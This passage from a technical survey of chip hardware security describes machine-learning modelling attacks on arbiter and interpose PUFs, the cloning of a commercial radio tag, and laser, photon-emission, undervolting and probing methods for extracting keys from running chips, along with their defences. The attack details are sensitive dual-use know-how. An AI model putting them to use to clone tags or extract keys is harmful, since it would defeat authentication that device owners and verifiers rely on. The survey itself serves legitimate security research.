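Unstable responses caused by the other chains only add noise to the data used to model a single chain, so an extra chain no longer multiplies the size of the search. In simulations of 128-stage chains, Becker's attack modelled 8 chains from 300,000 pairs in about three hours and 16 chains from 500,000 pairs in 34 hours, using 16 processor cores. When each chain received a separate challenge, the attack modelled 32 chains from 2 million pairs in 60 hours. Becker concluded that plain XOR arbiter PUFs are insecure whatever their size.

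Becker also cloned a commercial radio tag sold for access control, payment and protection against counterfeit medicines. The tag evaluates one 64-stage arbiter PUF on four rearrangements of each challenge and combines the results. Four runs of its protocol took a total of 172 milliseconds and yielded 1,024 response bits. A model trained on these bits for about 40 seconds on a laptop was right 85.8 per cent of the time, while the tag was consistent 87.5 per cent of the time. A programmable card costing under $25 then passed the supplier's authentication test. All ten tags that Becker tried were vulnerable, and a reader could query one in a wallet in someone's back pocket. Becker also combined responses from eight tags to make the equivalent of a 32-fold exclusive-or from real silicon, and modelled it from 400,000 challenge-response pairs in 13 minutes.

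Making the chains more reliable slows the attack. With eight chains that were each 99.8 per cent reliable, Becker needed 2.5 million challenge-response pairs and 17 hours. In 2017, Wisiol, Graebnitz and colleagues proved that majority votes over repeated races can stabilise any number of chains. They knew of no attack that could model the resulting PUF in a practical time. But an attacker with the chip can bring the noise back by running it at an extreme temperature or voltage, and a later attack needs no noise. *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs without reliability information* (2023) uses pairs of closely related challenges, which give a chain similar leads. If the responses differ, some chain's lead was probably near zero. The attack recovered chains one at a time from perfectly reliable PUFs, in simulation and on an FPGA.

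### Hiding part of the challenge

In 2019, Nguyen, Sahoo and colleagues proposed a different defence in *The Interpose PUF*. Their design has two layers, each an XOR arbiter PUF. The upper layer's response becomes an extra bit in the middle of the lower layer's challenge, and only the lower layer's response leaves the chip. An attacker who guesses the hidden bit can predict at most 75 per cent of responses with logistic regression. The hidden bit also defeats Becker's method, because the upper layer affects the output for only about half of all challenges. The designers presented a proof of security against all machine-learning attacks then known. They expected an interpose PUF with eight chains in each layer to be about as hard to learn as an XOR arbiter PUF with 12 chains.

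Wisiol, Mühl and colleagues showed in *Splitting the Interpose PUF* (2020) that an Interpose PUF with eight chains in each layer was only about as hard to model as an XOR arbiter PUF with eight chains. They found that logistic regression can learn a rough model of the lower layer even when the attacker guesses the hidden challenge bit supplied by the upper layer. For some challenges, this model predicts different responses depending on whether the hidden bit is 0 or 1, so the observed response indicates the bit's value and gives the attacker training data for the upper layer. With a model of the upper layer, the attacker can guess the hidden bit more accurately, retrain the lower-layer model, and repeat the process to improve both.

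The largest attacks needed hundreds of millions of challenge-response pairs and between one and eight weeks on an eight-core machine. A PUF that answers a million challenges a second would supply 300 million pairs in five minutes. Wisiol and colleagues noted that the interpose PUF still resisted Becker's reliability attack. Later attacks that train on both responses and their reliability have been extended to interpose PUFs, although these remain harder to model than XOR arbiter PUFs.

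The table compares attacks on simulated PUFs. The times come from different machines.

| Target | Attack | Pairs | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 chain, 64 stages | Rührmair and colleagues | 2,555 | 0.13 seconds | 99% |
| 4 chains, 64 stages | Rührmair and colleagues | 12,000 | 3.7 minutes | 99% |
| 6 chains, 64 stages | Rührmair and colleagues | 200,000 | 31 hours | 99% |
| 8 chains, 128 stages | Becker | 300,000 | 3.4 hours | 96% |
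| 16 chains, 128 stages | Becker | 500,000 | 34 hours | 90% |
| Interpose, 8 + 8 chains, 64 stages | Wisiol and colleagues | up to 300 million | 1 to 8 weeks | over 95% |
| Interpose, 1 + 9 chains, 64 stages | Wisiol and colleagues | up to 750 million | 1 to 8 weeks | over 95% |

Neural networks have since reduced the amount of data needed. *Neural Network Modeling Attacks on Arbiter-PUF-Based Designs*, from 2022, reports attacks on XOR and interpose PUFs with about a tenth of the data that earlier attacks needed, both on real chips and in simulation. It also covers feed-forward PUFs, in which the outcome of the race partway along sets a later switch. The reported number of challenge-response pairs needed to predict a seven-chain XOR PUF with over 90 per cent accuracy was 20 million in that study and 2.4 million in a 2024 attack.

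### Estimating resistance without an attack

Testing a new PUF only against existing attacks doesn't show whether it will resist future ones. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) presents a framework for bounding an attacker's success without training any model. The attacker receives *N* challenge-response pairs and has to predict the response to a new random challenge. The attacker's advantage is the probability of a correct prediction minus one half.

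To estimate it, the framework simulates at least a million PUFs of the same design with random delays and groups those that give the same responses to the *N* known challenges. The attacker cannot tell the members of a group apart. If most PUFs in the group that matches the real chip give the same response to a new challenge, that response is a good guess for the chip.

Fei and colleagues found that knowing a single challenge-response pair makes other responses measurably predictable. The effect was several times smaller for a feed-forward PUF than for a plain one. Adding stages beyond 32 or chains beyond five helped little. They also found a bias in the configurable tristate PUF, which switches between several kinds of circuit depending on the challenge. Nobody had publicly broken this design, but they concluded that it is insecure and that a suitable attack will follow.

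The method is useful for detecting such biases early, but it has trouble supporting a bound at realistic values of *N*. Each additional random challenge roughly halves the number of simulated PUFs that still match, so a million of them run out after a few dozen challenges, while real attacks use thousands or millions of challenges. Small groups of matching PUFs also distort the estimate, because two unrelated PUFs agree on half of all new challenges by chance and the formula counts that agreement as bias. Part of the reported rise in advantage with *N* may therefore come from shrinking groups.

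The framework also measures how much information the responses contain, not how hard that information is to use. A few input-output pairs are enough in principle to determine a modern cipher's 128-bit key, but the cipher is secure because nobody can search all the keys. A PUF could be secure for the same reason, so a large theoretical advantage does not prove that a practical attack exists. A bias after a single pair is still a bad sign, because a good cipher has no such bias.

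### When a model fails to learn

Researchers continue to claim that new PUFs resist machine learning. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi list a 2025 nanowire PUF described as "AI-resilient" because the attacks its designers tried predicted its responses with less than 62 per cent accuracy. Acharya, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF*, make a stronger claim for a circuit of resistors and capacitors that turns 32-bit challenges into 32-bit responses. They collected 80,000 challenge-response pairs in each configuration, held out 10 per cent for testing, and trained two kinds of neural network and three methods based on decision trees. All five models reproduced the training data perfectly but scored 50 to 53 per cent on the held-out responses, which Acharya and colleagues take as strong evidence that the PUF is unlearnable.

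The data do not support that conclusion. About 55 per cent of the response bits were 1s, so always answering 1 would have beaten all five models. The models scored perfectly on the training data but near random on new data, which means that they memorised the examples. They were a poor fit for the task, and their failure is little evidence of whether a better model would succeed.

The models also received the raw challenge bits, with no counterpart to the parity vector. That choice could make even a broken design look safe. In a 64-stage arbiter PUF, the last challenge bit alone predicts the response only about 54 per cent of the time, and most of the remaining information is in products of many bits, which are hard to learn with decision trees. A fair test would have been to run the same five models on the same number of pairs from a plain arbiter PUF. Acharya and colleagues instead compare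 their results with published figures for other designs, which were obtained with different models.

Noise can also make a PUF appear resistant to modelling. If a circuit answered at random, no model could predict its responses better than chance, but the circuit would be useless for identification. A model's prediction accuracy therefore means little without knowing how consistently the chip itself answers the same challenges. Acharya and colleagues cite earlier work for their circuit's reliability, but they also describe its responses as "non-deterministic", which would be a defect in a PUF.

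A convincing test would give the attacker the circuit diagram, a model built from its physics, hundreds of millions of pairs, repeated measurements and a free choice of challenges. Even if the attack failed, that would only show that the design resists known attacks. Wisiol and colleagues argue that an unconditional proof of resistance for PUFs of this kind would imply that P ≠ NP, which remains unproved. Ciphers and hash functions also lack such proofs, but the best have withstood decades of attack, whereas the interpose PUF was broken after about a year.

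### Hard problems and hashed responses

Some designs base their resistance on a mathematical problem that cryptographers already trust, such as learning parity with noise, which also protects Sanctum's helper data. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that strong PUFs built on this problem have security proofs, but object that these PUFs need too much circuitry to count as lightweight.

Lattice problems offer a similar route. In a typical construction, a weak PUF regenerates a secret list of numbers *s*. A challenge consists of a list *a* and a number *b*, and the chip computes *b* − *a*·*s* modulo a fixed number *q*. It answers 0 if the result is closer to 0 than to *q*/2, and 1 otherwise. This is how lattice-based encryption decrypts a bit, so if the challenges are properly formed ciphertexts, predicting the answers without *s* is as hard as breaking the encryption.

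However, an attacker who can choose challenges freely can easily find the first number in *s* by setting *a* to 1 followed by zeros and trying different values of *b*, because the answer changes at a point that depends on that number. The chip therefore has to restrict the challenges it accepts, so it loses the open interface that defines a strong PUF. It also has to reproduce *s* exactly, which requires error correction and helper data. It could then use this stable secret for ordinary cryptography.

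A chip can combine many responses and release only their hash, which leaves the attacker no individual responses to train on. Rührmair and colleagues agree that this stops modelling by anyone who cannot probe inside the chip. But the hash matches only if every bit is right. If each of 128 bits is right 95 per cent of the time, that happens about once in 700 attempts, so the chip has to correct errors before hashing. Becker points out that the helper data for this correction can reveal which responses are unreliable, which is the information the reliability attack needs.

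### Should a strong PUF carry a chip's identity?

Arbiter PUFs are unsuitable for chips that have to prove their identity to outsiders. An attacker can model the PUF while the chip is running, without opening it, and return the chip in working order. The model then works on any computer. For most designs, collecting data from each additional chip takes only seconds or minutes, so attacking a large number of chips is practical. An attacker who opens the package can also measure the stage delays from the faint light that switching transistors emit.

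Even an unbroken strong PUF would suit attestation badly, because the verifier has to know the correct responses. The verifier can keep a secret list of recorded challenge-response pairs, as in the bank-card scheme for optical tokens, or hold a model of the PUF, as readers do for the tag that Becker cloned. That tag stores its delay parameters encrypted, and every reader has the decryption key. Becker compares such a model to a shared secret key, because anyone who has the model can impersonate the chip. Protocols that prevent attackers from repeating challenges usually need a model too. If two companies or governments distrust each other, neither should accept evidence that the other could have forged.

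A signature made with a key from a weak PUF or fuses avoids this problem, because verifiers hold only the public key. It can also attest to the chip's firmware, whereas a PUF response shows only that the chip was present. An attacker cannot learn to predict the next signature by collecting earlier ones, however many, if the signature scheme is sound and the circuit does not leak the key.

Strong PUFs were attractive because they seemed to offer authentication without cryptographic circuitry, which matters for a tag that costs a few cents. A data-centre GPU already contains that circuitry, so a strong PUF would save almost nothing there.

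## Reading the key optically or by probe while the chip is powered

A chip has to hold its key in its circuits while it signs, so an attacker who has exposed the silicon can read the key from light, currents or voltages. An attacker has to read a PUF while it is powered, because it has no response to read when the power is off. Most of these methods leave the chip working, unlike the ion-beam readout of antifuses, so the attacker may be able to refit the cooler and put the chip back into service.

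### Why the back is exposed

Silicon absorbs a photon only if the photon has enough energy to free an electron, about 1.1 electronvolts. Visible photons have more than that, so silicon looks opaque. Near-infrared photons with wavelengths longer than about 1,100 nanometres have less, and most of them pass through the hundreds of micrometres of silicon behind the transistors.

Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues point out in *Is Backside the New Backdoor in Modern SoCs?* that the back therefore lacks the protection that metal wiring gives the front. Chipmakers also benefit from this access, because their engineers developed these optical methods to find faults in their own products. As a result, the instruments are sold commercially, and laboratories rent them out for a few hundred dollars an hour.

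An attacker can often reach the back of a chip that sits face down in its package by removing only the cooler and a metal lid. Mosavirik and Tajik (2024) argue in *BackMon* that many semi-invasive attacks have therefore become non-invasive.

### Moving data and still data

With methods that detect changes, the attacker usually makes the chip repeat an operation thousands or millions of times and averages the weak signals. Methods that detect steady states may need only one image, but the attacker has to stop the circuit while it holds the key.

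| Method | What the attacker measures | Data it reveals | Chip afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photon emission | Light from switching transistors | Moving | Works |
| Laser voltage probing | Changes in reflected laser light | Moving | Works |
| Thermal laser stimulation | Supply current while a laser warms the transistors | Still | Works |
| Laser logic state imaging | Reflected laser light while the supply voltage ripples | Still | Works |
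| Electromagnetic measurement | Fields from switching currents | Moving | Works |
| Impedance analysis | Radio waves reflected by the power connections | Still | Works, package closed |
| Needle microprobing | Voltage on a wire | Moving or still | Permanently cut, may fail |

**Photon emission** occurs when a transistor switches, because current flows through it briefly and a few of the fast-moving electrons give off infrared photons. A sensitive camera shows which transistors are active, and a fast detector records when each photon arrives. The attack uses no laser, so laser sensors don't detect it. However, the light fades steeply at the lower supply voltages that newer chips use.

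Laser voltage probing sends a beam through the back of the chip to a transistor. The beam reflects off the metal beyond the transistor. The transistor's voltage slightly changes how the silicon absorbs and bends light, so the brightness of the reflection follows the voltage. The attacker can also scan an area and filter the reflection for one frequency to map every circuit that switches at that frequency.

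**Laser logic state imaging** extends optical probing to circuits that are not switching. The attacker adds a small ripple to the chip's supply voltage. Transistors that are on pass the ripple into the reflected laser light, while those that are off produce almost no signal.

**Thermal laser stimulation** heats transistors with a laser beam. Warming one end of a transistor creates a small voltage through the Seebeck effect. If the transistor is on, this voltage reaches the other half of the memory cell and makes a transistor that should be off leak slightly more, which raises the chip's supply current by a few nanoamperes. In an SRAM cell, a 1 makes two diagonally opposite transistors sensitive to the beam, and a 0 makes the other two sensitive, so a scan of the cell reveals its bit. The photons have too little energy to flip the bit.

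**Electromagnetic measurement** uses a small coil above the chip to pick up the fields from switching currents. *Physical Characterization of Arbiter PUFs* (Tajik, Dietz and colleagues, 2014) cites an earlier attack of this kind on ring-oscillator PUFs. An attacker who can measure the oscillators' frequencies can work out the PUF's response. **Impedance analysis** reads data that isn't changing. The attacker sends radio-frequency signals into the chip's power connections and measures the reflections, which depend slightly on the bits in the chip's registers, the small memory elements that hold data during computation.

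**Needle microprobing** is the most direct method, because a fine needle touches a wire and measures its voltage. To reach the wire from the front, the attacker has to cut through the passivation and, on a modern chip, use a focused ion beam to connect the buried wire to a pad large enough for the needle. From the back, the attacker has to remove silicon. The chip must keep working despite this damage and the needle's capacitance, which slows the signal. Each needle measures one wire, so microprobing works best when the key travels bit by bit along a single line. If the chip moves 256 key bits in parallel, the attacker has to reach 256 wires.

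### Reading memory cells with heat

The SRAM PUF was an early target for thermal laser stimulation. In *Invasive PUF Analysis* (2013), Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues scanned the SRAM of two microcontrollers they had set up as PUFs. One scan covered about 500 bytes on a chip with features of about 600 nm, and the other covered about 900 bytes on a chip with features of about 300 nm. An SRAM PUF's response stays in its cells from power-up until something overwrites it, so the attacker only has to keep the chip powered and idle during the scan.

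The group had also made a physical copy of an SRAM PUF. They used a focused ion beam to trim transistors in a second chip until its memory powered up in the same pattern as the first.

In *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* (2018), Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues extracted a complete 256-bit key from a 20 nm Xilinx FPGA. The 2013 scans had not recovered a key, and the researchers argue that earlier work had shown only that changes in the data were visible, without interpreting patterns beyond single bits. The key they extracted was in battery-backed SRAM, which has a reputation for being safer than eFuses because the chip can erase it when it detects tampering.

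The FPGA was switched off during the attack, so it could not detect anything. The battery that preserved the key also supplied the current that the attackers measured. Because the battery powered nothing else on the chip, this current had unusually little noise. Developing the attack took less than seven hours.

Krachenfels, Dietz and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout*, repeated the earlier attack with about $100,000 of equipment. The microscope used in the earlier attack typically costs between $500,000 and $1 million. They scanned the key memory in about seven minutes, using the 2018 map of which cell held which bit. The seven minutes therefore count toward *c*, the effort needed for each further chip, and exclude the work of developing the attack.

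The result is less general than the 20 nm label implies, because each cell of the key memory measures about 2.8 by 3.1 micrometres, around ten times larger than Lohrke and colleagues expected at that node. Krachenfels and colleagues attribute the size to requirements for reliability and low leakage. They also read individual SRAM bits on a 180 nm microcontroller, whose cells were smaller, about 2.5 by 1.9 micrometres.

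These experiments show that a laser can read cells a few micrometres across. Lohrke and colleagues consider every chip with SRAM vulnerable in principle, including those with SRAM PUFs. But a PUF made from the smallest SRAM cells of a recent process would be a much harder target, and none of the experiments tested one.

### Timing an arbiter PUF by its own light

An attacker can measure an arbiter PUF's delays from the photons the chip emits, rather than infer them from its responses with machine learning. Tajik, Nedospasov and colleagues (2016), in *Photonic Side-Channel Analysis of Arbiter PUFs*, built an eight-stage PUF on a 180 nm programmable logic chip. They sent signals down the PUF's two paths, recorded when photons appeared at the end of each, and repeated this 50 million times for every challenge. The arrival time of a single photon was uncertain by 190 picoseconds, but averaging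 reduced the error to 6 picoseconds. Each challenge took 12.5 seconds, and the equipment cost about 30,000 euros.

The team changed one challenge bit at a time to find how much each stage added to the delays. They added up these effects to predict the responses to the other 247 challenges and got 95 per cent right. The design needs two measurements per stage and two more as a reference, so a 64-stage version would need 130, which would take about 27 minutes at 12.5 seconds each.

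An optical attack isn't worthwhile against a plain arbiter PUF, because a modelling attack is much easier. The optical attack is more useful when the designer hides the individual responses by combining many chains with exclusive-or or by hashing. The attacker measures each chain before the chip combines the responses, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of chains.

The 95 per cent figure needs some caution because the circuit had no arbiter, and the team calculated its "real" responses from optical delay measurements too. They tested whether the delays add up as the model predicts, but did not compare the predictions with the output of a working PUF.

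Tajik and colleagues also tried the attack on a 60 nm FPGA. Its transistors emitted about a tenth as much light, although neighbouring logic cells were still distinguishable. Electrical measurements then showed that only two of the eight stages in one of the two paths responded to the challenge. They judged further optical work pointless without a better PUF, so they did not establish whether the attack works at 60 nm.

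### Following the key into the registers

For a chip that signs attestation reports, the main target is the finished key. Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues used laser voltage probing to attack a PUF-based key generator on a 60 nm FPGA in *No Place to Hide* (2016). The generator followed a scheme that protects the configuration of commercial FPGAs. The chip XORs an encrypted key stored in ordinary memory with a key from a PUF to produce the finished key, which exists only while the chip is running.

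The team restarted the circuit in a loop. After each restart, registers that received a 1 switched from 0 to 1, and the others stayed at 0. A laser map filtered at the restart frequency therefore showed the 1s as bright spots and left the 0s dark. The team read the encrypted key, the PUF key and the real key this way.

In a second version of the generator, the bits moved one at a time through a row of registers. The whole key passed through the first register, so the team could read it by holding the beam at a single point. The signal varied by only about 100 parts per million, so they averaged it over many restarts. The bits were still easy to distinguish with 100,000 repetitions, the fewest the instrument's software allowed.

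Lohrke and colleagues also measured the frequency of one ring oscillator in the PUF. They found the approximate range with an inexpensive radio receiver on the supply line, then used the laser to isolate that oscillator. Increasing the laser's power shifted the frequency by about 0.15 per cent. This shift doesn't matter if the attacker probes every oscillator in the same way, because the response depends only on which of two oscillators is faster.

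This was a proof of concept with 8-bit keys, and the researchers had chosen the key values and placed the circuits themselves. Even so, the experiment shows that a PUF key is exposed during use. The chip puts the key in registers whether it comes from fuses or from a PUF's decoder, and an attacker can read it there. *LaserEscape* (2024) similarly observes that many root keys are vulnerable while the chip copies them from memory into registers.

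### Finding the right register

An FPGA's registers form a regular grid, and researchers who wrote the design know what each one holds. In a finished processor, a few hundred key registers may be scattered among billions of transistors. Finding them accounts for much of *F*, the cost of attacking the first chip of a model.

A chip's own test circuits can help the attacker. Most large chips contain scan chains, which connect registers into a long row during testing so that engineers can shift data in and out. Kiyan, Renkes and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Looking-Glass*, consider an attacker at a company that tests chips for their designer. The attacker proceeds as follows:

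1. Store known data in a training chip during normal operation, then switch to test mode and shift out the chain. The positions that change with the data are those of the registers that hold it.
2. Shift a single 1 to one of those positions, stop the clock, and use laser logic state imaging to see where on the die the 1 is.
3. Point the laser at the same place on a finished chip while it runs normally. Disabling the test mode after production doesn't prevent this, because the register has not moved.

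The team tried this on a 250 nm USB interface chip with 2,100 registers in its chain, and read data that the chip was transmitting in normal operation. On a 60 nm FPGA, they also recovered the key of a six-register chain that scrambled its test data. The attack on the interface chip took about 17.6 hours, nearly all of it spent mapping the die. Reading one signal then took about half a minute. The mapping is part of *F*, while *c* includes only the reading and the handling of each chip.

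Designers can leave sensitive registers out of the scan chain. Kiyan and colleagues note that the Caliptra project strongly recommends this for the key that decrypts its fuses. Lohrke and colleagues suggested placing the key's registers in a scrambled order, so that an attacker who can read the bits doesn't know how to assemble them. But every chip made from the same masks has the same order, so the attacker only has to work it out once.

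Engineers have since used laser probing on products they did not design. *FEAL* (2026) describes reading firmware instructions from two commercial microcontrollers while they ran. Chips made on advanced processes are harder to probe because, below 10 nm, several transistors fit inside one laser spot. *Extracting signals in crosstalk environments through Laser Perturbation Probing* (2026) presents a method for separating the transistors' signals with a second beam.

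### Freezing a chip with its key in place

Methods that read static data need the key to stay in place for minutes or hours, but a well-designed chip erases it within a fraction of a second. Stopping the clock would keep the key in the registers, but secure chips often generate their own clock internally and may erase their secrets if it stops.

In 2013, Nedospasov and colleagues halted part of an Infineon smartcard chip by lowering its supply voltage. According to *Chypnosis* (Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, 2025), this set off the chip's low-voltage detectors, which cleared the registers but not the SRAM. A chip that encrypted its SRAM would therefore have been safe from this attack. Mitard and colleagues found a way to preserve the registers as well, and demonstrated it on 28 nm AMD/Xilinx FPGAs.

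The attack works because a chip needs less voltage to hold data than to switch. As the supply voltage falls, transistors become too weak to drive the circuits connected to them, so the clock signal stops spreading across the chip. Registers and SRAM cells only have to hold their own state, so within a narrow voltage range they keep their data after all switching has stopped. The researchers call this state hibernation. The chip resumes work if the voltage rises again, but the data are lost if it falls further. The researchers used photon emission to confirm that a ring oscillator had stopped, and a laser to confirm that the clock circuits had stopped too.

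The researchers tested two published clock sensors, each designed to overwrite sensitive registers with random data if the clock stops. Both detected the stop, but the overwriting failed because the logic responsible for it had also stopped. The FPGA's built-in voltage monitor raised an alarm when the voltage fell slowly, but not when it fell quickly. After a hibernation, the researchers could return the chip to normal voltage while its external clock was stopped, and the clock sensor did not trigger.

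They then read data from the frozen chips using impedance analysis and laser logic state imaging. They used impedance analysis to attack an encryption circuit that splits its key into three random parts. After training a statistical model on 20,000 measurements, they recovered all three parts of the first key byte from a single frozen state, which they measured repeatedly to reduce noise. With laser logic state imaging, they could tell whether a frozen register held a 0 or a 1, although the contrast was lower than at normal voltage.

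Imaging one register took about 35 minutes. At that rate, imaging 256 registers one by one would take about six days, though a single image could cover several neighbouring registers. The frozen chip keeps the key for as long as the attacker maintains its supply voltage.

The attack requires access to the chip's core power supply. The researchers used development boards that provide this access, and modified one of them. They recovered only one byte of a key, and took their laser images of a test register. They did not test the proprietary sensors in commercial smartcards, but any sensor whose response depends on ordinary clocked logic could fail for the same reason.

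Mitard and colleagues suggest sensors that can both detect the attack and destroy the data without a clock. Researchers had proposed such circuits, including latches that destroy their own contents, but nobody had built and tested them when *Chypnosis* appeared. In the meantime, board designers can route the core power supply through the inner layers of the circuit board, so that an attacker has to drill to reach it and may damage the board. They can also add tamper sensors to the board or put it in a tamper-sensitive enclosure.

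### Sensing a laser or a missing cooler

Lohrke and colleagues point out that a light sensor built into the silicon is unlikely to detect the probing beam, because silicon is transparent to it. Designers therefore look for the beam's heat. *LaserEscape* does this with circuits whose delay changes when a laser warms them. If they detect a laser, the chip moves the sensitive circuit elsewhere. This worked on a 28 nm FPGA, which can rewire itself, but a GPU could not do the same because its circuits are fixed.

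*LaserEscape* also noted in 2024 that nobody had fabricated and tested any of the few published defences against optical probing. Alioto, Zhang and colleagues have since tested one on a 28 nm chip, in *Laser Voltage Probing Attack Detection via Leakage Shift Monitoring Without Dedicated Sensors* (2025). Their circuit briefly disconnects the protected logic from its power supply and monitors how fast the voltage drops. Laser heat makes transistors leak much more current, so the voltage drops faster. Because the protected logic acts as its own sensor, the design adds 4.35 per cent to the chip's area, 13.3 times less than the best earlier design.

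In Alioto and colleagues' tests, the margin between normal operation and an attack was well above six standard deviations. If the readings follow a normal distribution, a six-sigma threshold would give about one false alarm in a billion checks. Such a low rate is essential if an alarm permanently disables an expensive processor.

The sensor is a practical defence against laser probing on a running chip, but it does not detect photon emission or impedance analysis, because neither heats the chip. Undervolting is another important test, because the chip would also have to complete its response after most of its logic had stopped.

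Impedance monitoring can detect an earlier stage of the attack, when the attacker removes the fan or heat sink. Mosavirik and Tajik built a circuit on a 16 nm AMD chip that disturbs the chip's power supply at many frequencies and measures the response. Removing the fan or heat sink changes the electrical surroundings of the package, and the circuit detected this change by comparing its measurements with a stored profile. The method needs no special packaging, but the measurements also vary with temperature, so the chip has to store profiles for different temperatures.

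This check suits a PUF well, because the chip can run it at start-up before regenerating the key. It would not have prevented the attack on battery-backed memory, because the main circuits were off during that attack. A data-centre operator would also need an authorised way to replace a cooler without setting off the alarm.

### Hiding the key from the probe

Masking is the standard defence against attackers who measure power consumption. The chip splits each secret bit into random shares whose exclusive-or equals the bit, and it chooses new shares for each operation, so averaging many runs mixes measurements of different random values. But an attacker who freezes the chip's state can read all the shares from the same moment and combine them, as Mitard and colleagues did. Masking still makes laser voltage probing harder, because that method depends on repeating the operation. Many root keys,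 however, are fixed values that the chip cannot mask while copying them from memory.

Limiting restarts also works against methods that need repetition. The 20 nm FPGA in the thermal laser attack could count failed or excessive starts and erase its key when the count passed a limit. Lohrke and colleagues chose their method partly because it bypassed this protection. It needed only a single scan, and the chip never had to start.

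Circuit designers can also reduce the optical signal itself. In *Lo-RISK* (2023), Parvin, Ahmadi-Pour and colleagues propose a processor core designed to leak less information when probed with a laser. In *Integrating Optical Probing Security Evaluation Framework Into ASIC Design Flow* (2026), Parvin, Sill Torres and Drechsler describe a tool that lets designers assess such changes before manufacture. They argue that many other defences are too expensive because they require changes to the fabrication process.

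An opaque layer on the back of the chip would block both lasers and photon emission, but an attacker can remove a plain coating. Kiyan and colleagues favour an active version, in which light sources on the chip shine on the layer and detectors check the reflection. They call this structure inexpensive and consider protecting the back the only effective defence against optical attacks. But Mosavirik and Tajik call defences of this type very costly and highly customised. On a large processor, the layer would also have to conduct heat to the cooler.

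### Erasing the key

Erasing the key after each use gives an attacker less time to read it, but this is less effective against someone who can restart the chip or freeze it at the right moment. The attestation key has to stay in memory, but it is less valuable than the identity key because it can sign reports for only one firmware version.

Whether and how easily a chip can permanently erase its key after an alarm depends on how the key is stored. A chip with battery-backed memory can clear the cells. A chip with fuses can program the remaining blank bits, which destroys the stored value but takes time and a suitable voltage. A chip with a PUF can clear the current key, but its transistor mismatches remain, so the PUF will produce the same response at the next start. Deleting the helper data does not help if the attacker has kept a copy. To disable such a chip permanently, the designer needs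 a separate lock, such as a fuse that the start-up circuitry checks before it reads the PUF.

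## Whether opening the chip destroys a PUF key

Experiments have shown that opening a chip does not necessarily destroy the key from an SRAM PUF, the type that commercial chips mainly use. Supporters of PUFs have long claimed that it does, because the key comes from tiny physical differences that opening the chip should disturb. By that reasoning, an attacker who thinned the silicon to aim a laser at the circuits would find a different key. The claim holds up better for PUFs built into a coating or cover around the circuits, but the published tests of those involve small circuit boards, not AI accelerators.

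### Why an SRAM PUF survives

Tampering destroys a key only if it changes more of the response than the error correction can repair. An SRAM PUF's response depends on the threshold voltages of its transistors, which are in a very thin layer at one face of the silicon. Grinding away the silicon behind that layer barely affects it. *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* (Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues, 2014) reports that an attacker can remove as much as 99 per cent of the chip's thickness without changing the response, and describes the tamper evidence of PUFs as "generally assumed and seldom verified".

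An attacker can shut down the processor's logic and still read the PUF response from the SRAM, because each cell contains both the random mismatch and the circuit that turns it into a bit. Helfmeier and colleagues include a laser image of the memory in a 180 nm microcontroller. The image is too coarse to show the layout of the cells, but it shows the values they hold.

Reliability and tamper evidence also conflict. Manufacturers want a PUF that gives the same key in heat, in cold and after years of use, but a PUF that tolerates those changes will also tolerate many kinds of tampering. Suppose a design can correct errors in up to 15 per cent of its cells, and only 3 per cent normally flip. If an attack flipped another 10 per cent, the PUF would still produce the correct key.

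Gassend and colleagues argued in 2002 that removing the layers above a wire in a delay-based PUF changes the wire's delay. This argument applies to attacks from the front of the chip. Measurements from the back leave those layers in place, and researchers have made such measurements on working ring oscillators and arbiter chains.

### Copying the PUF itself

In 2013, researchers copied an SRAM PUF with a focused ion beam. They first characterised the target's cells, according to slides by Nedospasov and colleagues. Working from the back of a second chip, they then disconnected or trimmed selected transistors. These edits determine a cell's starting value because weakening one side makes the other dominate at power-up. The altered memory remained fully functional.

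The method is laborious for a long response. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, any two chips differed in 46.8 per cent of their cells. At that rate, copying a response of 2,904 cells would take about 1,360 edits, although the error correction would make some of them unnecessary.

Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann (2013) found a way to clone an SRAM PUF without opening the package. Their attack uses remanence decay, the gradual loss of data from memory after the power goes off. A cell keeps its old value if the power returns quickly, but takes its normal start-up value after a longer interruption. Some cells make this change sooner than others.

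In a simplified version of the attack, an attacker fills a 256-cell memory with 0s and cuts the power so briefly that nothing changes. The attacker knows the contents and can predict any output the chip computes from them. A slightly longer interruption lets one cell revert to 1, which changes the output. The attacker then tries each of the 256 cells until the prediction matches the new output. If half the cells start up as 1, repeating this step about 128 times recovers the response with at most 32,768 guesses.

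The attack by Oren and colleagues requires write access to the memory, precise control of the power, and an output that depends on the response. A designer can remove the first condition by preventing software from writing to the PUF's cells. An error-correcting decoder would hide some single-cell changes and force the attacker to search in larger steps. Oren and colleagues tested the attack on two SRAM PUF designs in 65 nm chips and discussed countermeasures.

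### What an SRAM PUF is still worth

An attacker who knows the PUF's response seldom needs a physical copy of the PUF, because any computer with the key can sign attestation reports. A copy is useful mainly for counterfeiting, where a replacement chip has to regenerate the original's key while running unmodified software.

The attacker may not need the PUF response. Helfmeier and colleagues note that a chip has to decrypt data before processing it, so an attacker with a probe can ignore the PUF and collect the decrypted data elsewhere. They conclude that a PUF "adds only a layer of obfuscation" against a fully invasive attacker.

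That judgement is fair for an attacker who can probe a running chip, but it gives little weight to the protection a PUF offers when the power is off. That protection matters more now than in 2014, because an ion beam can read antifuses that many engineers then considered unreadable. An SRAM PUF still forces the attacker to work on a live chip. It doesn't detect the attack or protect anything else on the chip, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

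### Putting the PUF in the attacker's way

A PUF can detect intrusion if its random structure lies between the attacker and the circuits. An early example is the coating PUF, which Tuyls and colleagues proposed in 2006. The chip is covered with a coating that contains randomly arranged particles, and it derives a key from the capacitance at many points beneath the coating. Drilling or etching the coating changes the capacitance and therefore the key.

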